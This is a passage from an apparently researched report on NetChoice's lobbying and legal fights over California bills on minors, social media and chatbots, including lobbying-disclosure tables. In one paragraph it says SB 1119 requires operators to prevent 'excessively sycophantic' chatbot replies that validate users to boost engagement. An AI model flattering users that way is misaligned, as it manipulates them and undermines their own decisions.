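The California State Assembly's *Governor's Veto* (2025) reproduces Newsom's message, in which he wrote that the bill's broad restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. Lilly had made a similar argument for NetChoice, predicting that companies would withdraw products for children. Both saw educational value in AI, but Newsom stressed that teenagers needed to learn how to use it safely, while Lilly stressed the tools they would lose.

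Newsom did not adopt the rest of NetChoice's case. He did not mention the First Amendment or factual accuracy, or claim that children would end up with chatbots built for adults. Lilly had dismissed AB 1064 and SB 7 as "AI doomerism", but Newsom called the interactions that AB 1064 targeted "abhorrent" and promised to work on a new bill the next year.

Newsom's veto message was closer to CCIA's position. Before the final Assembly vote, CCIA's coalition had argued that AB 1064 would effectively ban general-purpose AI for minors, and its veto request asked for a chance to refine the bill in the next session. Newsom had therefore probably heard the argument that the bill amounted to a ban well before NetChoice wrote to him. He also pointed to SB 243 as a framework to build on, an alternative that NetChoice's letter did not mention.

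### Whether such laws fail in court

Lilly warned Newsom that California "repeatedly loses legal challenges to its tech legislation" and that a law protects nobody once a court has struck it down. The best support for this warning is NetChoice's case against the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a 2022 law on online services that children are likely to use. NetChoice won preliminary injunctions against it in 2023 and 2025. Such orders block enforcement of a law while a case continues, but they are not final rulings on whether the law is constitutional.

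SB 976, the 2024 law on "addictive feeds", fits the warning much less well. It bars platforms from showing minors personalised feeds without a parent's consent and limits notifications at night and during school hours. Newsom signed it despite NetChoice's veto request, and NetChoice sued in November 2024. Techdirt's *NetChoice Sues California Once Again* (2024) called the law "obviously unconstitutional".

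The courts mostly ruled against NetChoice. On 31 December 2024, District Judge Edward Davila blocked the limits on notifications but refused to block the main restriction on feeds. Further orders kept the whole law on hold during NetChoice's appeal. On 9 September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, also declined to block the feed restriction. It held that NetChoice could not challenge how the restriction applied to its members unless those members took part in the case, because feeds differ between platforms. NetChoice did win on a smaller provision, which hid "like" counts from minors by default.

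That decision came less than three weeks before the veto request. Lilly cited the victory over the design code but did not mention SB 976.

Google, Meta and TikTok then went to court themselves. In August 2026 a federal judge rejected their requests to block the law, leaving California able to enforce its feed restriction, according to MediaPost's *California Can Enforce Social Media Recommendation Restrictions, Judge Says* (2026). He reasoned that personalised feeds for minors were a "mirror" of users' own interests and not free speech, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*. The companies may still win, as the dispute was continuing in mid-September, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *Meta v. Bonta* that the law violates teenagers' First Amendment rights (Mackey, 2026, *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law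 Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*).

The ruling on feeds would not necessarily have protected AB 1064. A feed selects posts that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot produces the words itself, so a court might more readily treat a limit on chatbots as a limit on speech. However, the Assembly analysts had defended the bill with a distinction similar to the judge's, between how a product works and what it expresses. Judging by NetChoice's record, a legal challenge to AB 1064 was a real risk, though the law might have survived it.

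NetChoice has also challenged AB 56 in court, one of the two bills that Newsom signed despite its letter. *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’* (Bilyk, 2026) reported on the lawsuit in October 2026, a year after the signing. According to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*, NetChoice argues that the warning labels would force platforms to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government. Lilly had made the same objection to Newsom.

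### The 2026 chatbot law

Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, keeping his promise of a new bill. Common Sense Media and OpenAI had first proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children, but they dropped it after other advocates said the Legislature should handle the issue. Padilla's SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill, AB 2023, built on that proposal, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) explains.

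Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to have safety plans and to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The version the Assembly committee considered in July set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, which only a parent could change. It also required annual independent audits and let children who suffered actual harm sue.

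The July version went further than AB 1064 in several respects, but it left out the test that opponents had called a ban. Operators had to assess risks and take preventive measures, and could keep offering chatbots to children if they did. It also dropped the comparison with factual accuracy that Lilly had attacked. Instead, it required operators to prevent "excessively sycophantic" responses, meaning those that validate a user to increase engagement and are likely to undermine the user's ability to make their own decisions.

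NetChoice has no known public position on SB 1119. In July the Assembly committee named a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the American Innovators Network as the main critics. OpenAI, which was a NetChoice member by January 2026, supported the law. A campaign against it would therefore have put NetChoice at odds with one of its members, as its opposition to AB 1043 had done.

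## What the lobbying disclosures show

NetChoice paid a Sacramento lobbying firm, Capitol Advocacy, $90,000 in the first nine months of 2024. Only two bills appear in all three of the firm's quarterly reports for that period, and both concerned children's use of the internet. SB 1047 does not appear in any of the reports. No NetChoice lobbying report from 2025 has been found, so it is unknown whether the association paid anyone to lobby on AB 1064 or SB 243.

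### Payments by quarter

The 2024 figures come from California Target Book's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act*, a page on SB 976 that republishes the Cal-Access filings mentioning the bill. The session total covers payments since January 2023.

| Quarter | Firm | Payment | Session total | Bills named | Filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | Capitol Advocacy | $30,000 | $149,534 | AB 1949, AB 2461, AB 2811, SB 976, SB 1444 | 2912913 |
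| April–June 2024 | Capitol Advocacy | $0 | $149,534 | AB 886, AB 1791, AB 1800, AB 1949, AB 2529, AB 2930, AB 3172, SB 697, SB 976, SB 1154, SB 1444 | 2935619 |
| July–September 2024 | Capitol Advocacy | $60,000 | $209,534 | AB 1949, SB 976 | 2980951 |
| October–December 2024 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| All four quarters of 2025 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

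A "not found" result does not establish that NetChoice spent nothing. After September 2024, it may have kept Capitol Advocacy, hired another firm or stopped paying for lobbying in Sacramento.

The doubled payment in July–September probably included late fees for April–June, rather than reflecting a late-summer increase in lobbying. Capitol Advocacy reported work on eleven bills in April–June but no payment. Over the three quarters, NetChoice paid an average of $30,000, the same as in January–March. The session totals also imply that it paid $119,534 in 2023, or just under $30,000 a quarter. These figures suggest a flat fee of about $10,000 a month, although the reports do not give the terms of the contract.

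NetChoice was not an unusually large client of the firm, whose July–September filing also covers its other clients. California Target Book shows that one of them, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, had paid $260,757 over the same session. Its *Public contracts* lists $160,000 paid by the Security Industry Association.

CalMatters also tracks gifts and campaign donations. It lists only two for NetChoice, dinners for Assemblymembers Joe Patterson and Bill Essayli on 8 February 2023, which cost $196.88 in total.

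### The bills NetChoice lobbied on

Only two bills appear in all three reports: SB 976, on social media feeds, and AB 1949, which would have tightened limits on the use and sale of minors' personal data. In the spring, Capitol Advocacy also lobbied the attorney general about both. Other entries include AB 886, which would have made large platforms pay news outlets, and AB 2461, on user authentication. The firm also contacted the California Law Revision Commission, which recommends changes to the law, about antitrust.

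AI was a smaller part of NetChoice's lobbying. The table shows the clearest examples from the filings and from the hearing appearances that CalMatters lists.

| Bill | What it would have done | NetChoice's recorded involvement |
|---|---|---|
| AB 331 (2023) | Require checks for discrimination in automated tools used for decisions such as hiring | Margaret Gladstein testified on 18 April 2023 |
| AB 2930 (2024) | Revive the main ideas of AB 331 | Named in reports for April–June 2024 |
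| AB 3211 (2024) | Require AI-generated content to carry markers of its origin | Cameron Demetre testified on 16 April 2024 |
| AB 2811 (2024) | Require lawyers to keep a record of whether they used generative AI in court documents | Named in the firm's report for January–March 2024 |
| SB 1154 (2024) | Restrict pricing algorithms that use competitors' confidential data | Named in reports for April–June 2024 |

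Gladstein is a Capitol Advocacy lobbyist. CalMatters' *Capitol Advocacy* lists an appearance by Gladstein on an unrelated bill in April 2025, but this does not show NetChoice was still a client. It is unclear whether Demetre or Shane Lavigne, the third person who testified for NetChoice, worked for the firm.

NetChoice also reportedly signed a joint letter on AB 2655, a 2024 bill that required large platforms to remove or label deceptive AI-generated election content. No copy of the letter has been found, so its date and arguments are unknown. The bill does not appear in any NetChoice filing found so far.

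The last NetChoice testimony that CalMatters lists was on AB 886 in June 2024, but the group has kept taking positions on bills since then. In the 2025–2026 session, it opposed bills including AB 1709, on age restrictions for online platforms, and AB 1776, on antitrust.

### Why SB 1047 is missing

Other opponents of SB 1047 did report lobbying on it. Chamber of Progress, CCIA and Meta each named the bill in their reports for all three quarters from January to September 2024. California Target Book's *Income taxation* shows that the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which signed the August 2024 letter with NetChoice, named it in its April–June and July–September reports. At least six firms lobbied for Amazon in July–September, and five of them listed SB 1047.

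NetChoice's members named the bill less consistently. Snap named it in its January–March report but not in its next two quarterly reports. X, which still filed as Twitter, Inc., left it out of its April–June report.

SB 1047's absence from Capitol Advocacy's reports probably means that NetChoice did not pay the firm to work on it. NetChoice's own report for April–June, filing 2922431, lists the same eleven bills as the firm's and also omits SB 1047. The next quarter matters most because the joint letter asking for a veto was dated 27 August. If NetChoice's Washington staff handled the letter, Capitol Advocacy would have had no reason to report it.

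NetChoice's own July–September report could settle the question, but it has not been found. It should be on California Target Book's page for SB 976, because the lobbying firm reported lobbying on that bill for NetChoice that quarter. Either the database is incomplete or NetChoice described its work differently.

Even a complete set of reports might leave some doubt, because a bill can be missing from the filings even when NetChoice argued about it at a public hearing. Demetre testified on AB 3211 in the April–June 2024 quarter, for which both NetChoice's report and the firm's are public. Neither report names AB 3211 or AB 3080, an age-verification bill on which Demetre testified the same day. If Demetre worked for another firm, that firm's report might list the two bills, but NetChoice's own report should still have listed them.

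### How the spending compares

The fairest comparison for 2024 uses only what each organisation paid outside firms. The amounts below are minimums because California Target Book groups filings by bill, so a firm that worked on other bills may not appear.

| Client | July–September 2024 | January 2023–September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| NetChoice | $60,000 | $209,534 |
| Chamber of Progress | $45,000 | $220,000 |
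| Meta | $79,250 | $1.05 million |
| Amazon | $282,429 | $1.44 million |

By this measure, NetChoice spent about as much as Chamber of Progress, a similar trade group, and far less than two of its largest members. The totals for the longer period for Chamber of Progress and Meta each include a firm whose last known report came before July 2024, so the actual gap between NetChoice and Meta may be wider. No comparable figures were found for TechNet, CCIA or Google.

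Google spent almost $11 million from July to September 2024, nearly 90 times as much as in the same months of 2023, according to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials*. Much of that went into a fight over whether technology companies should pay news outlets, the subject of AB 886 and of SB 1327, a proposed tax to support local journalism. The total is therefore a poor measure of Google's effort against SB 1047. It also includes every kind of payment to influence the state, so comparing it with NetChoice's $60,000 in fees would exaggerate the difference.

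Among NetChoice's peers, Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported nearly $200,000 in lobbying for the first half of 2025, and CCIA reported $60,000, according to Lima-Strong, who found that all three had worked on both AB 1064 and SB 243. The American Innovators Network reported $40,000. These totals also cover many other bills. Wu (2025), in *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills*, put technology companies' combined lobbying in Sacramento at $2.5 million or more over the same six months.

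Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* reported that Meta spent nearly $5 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google more than $3 million. Both companies' spending jumped in the second half of the year, as the session ended, and both listed AB 1064 in their filings. Bauer-Kahan said that social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the session's last week. The newspaper found the claim hard to verify but thought the filings gave it some support.

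Meta and Google were NetChoice members in November 2025, but these figures don't show that they lobbied through NetChoice on AB 1064. Google has paid other groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the Connected Commerce Council, to influence legislators on its behalf, according to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025).

### Limits of the data

The filings do not divide payments among bills, so NetChoice's spending on AI cannot be reliably calculated. The report for July–September 2024 lists $60,000 for Capitol Advocacy and only two bills, but part of that money was probably the spring's fee, in which case it also paid for work on AB 2930 and the other bills in the April–June report.

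NetChoice's April–June report lists only bill numbers, so its stance has to be found in letters and testimony. Some filers volunteer their positions on the forms. The California Land Title Association's 2024 reports, for example, group bills by whether it opposed, supported or was neutral on them. The Markup found that Google had registered to lobby on 17 bills in 2025 but had publicly taken a position on just one.

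Adding NetChoice's own reports to the firm's would count each fee twice, giving a total of $120,000 instead of $60,000. Republished data can also cause double counting. California Target Book lists a $32,000 payment from Meta to the firm Axiom Advisors twice, although the running total shows that Meta paid it only once.

Work by NetChoice's own staff is harder to trace. Lilly's 2025 veto request carries a Washington address, and the salary paid for writing it would not appear in a Sacramento firm's report, though it might appear in NetChoice's. California's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) advised in 2026 that a lobbyist employer must report what it pays anyone to influence legislation, even someone who does not qualify as a lobbyist, unless a specific exception applies. NetChoice has not published the details needed to determine whether an exception would cover a few hours spent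 on a letter.

Bill numbers can also mislead, because filings do not include the legislative session and the Legislature restarts its numbering every two years. A search for AB 1008, a 2024 privacy bill, also returns early 2025 reports from the city of Pismo Beach, which was almost certainly lobbying on a new bill with the same number. Searches for AB 1064 therefore require checking the dates. Some filers also seem to reuse old lists of bills. TechEquity Collaborative, a housing and labour advocacy group, still listed SB 1047 in its report for January–March 2025, months after the veto.

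Position letters would fill some of these gaps, but the Legislature does not have to publish them. *California Lawmakers Reject Lobbying Transparency Bills to Explore Other Options* (Cai, June 2026) reports that lawmakers rejected two bills in 2026 that would have required the Legislature to post all such letters online. They chose instead to look for ways to make the letters easier to obtain without a new law.
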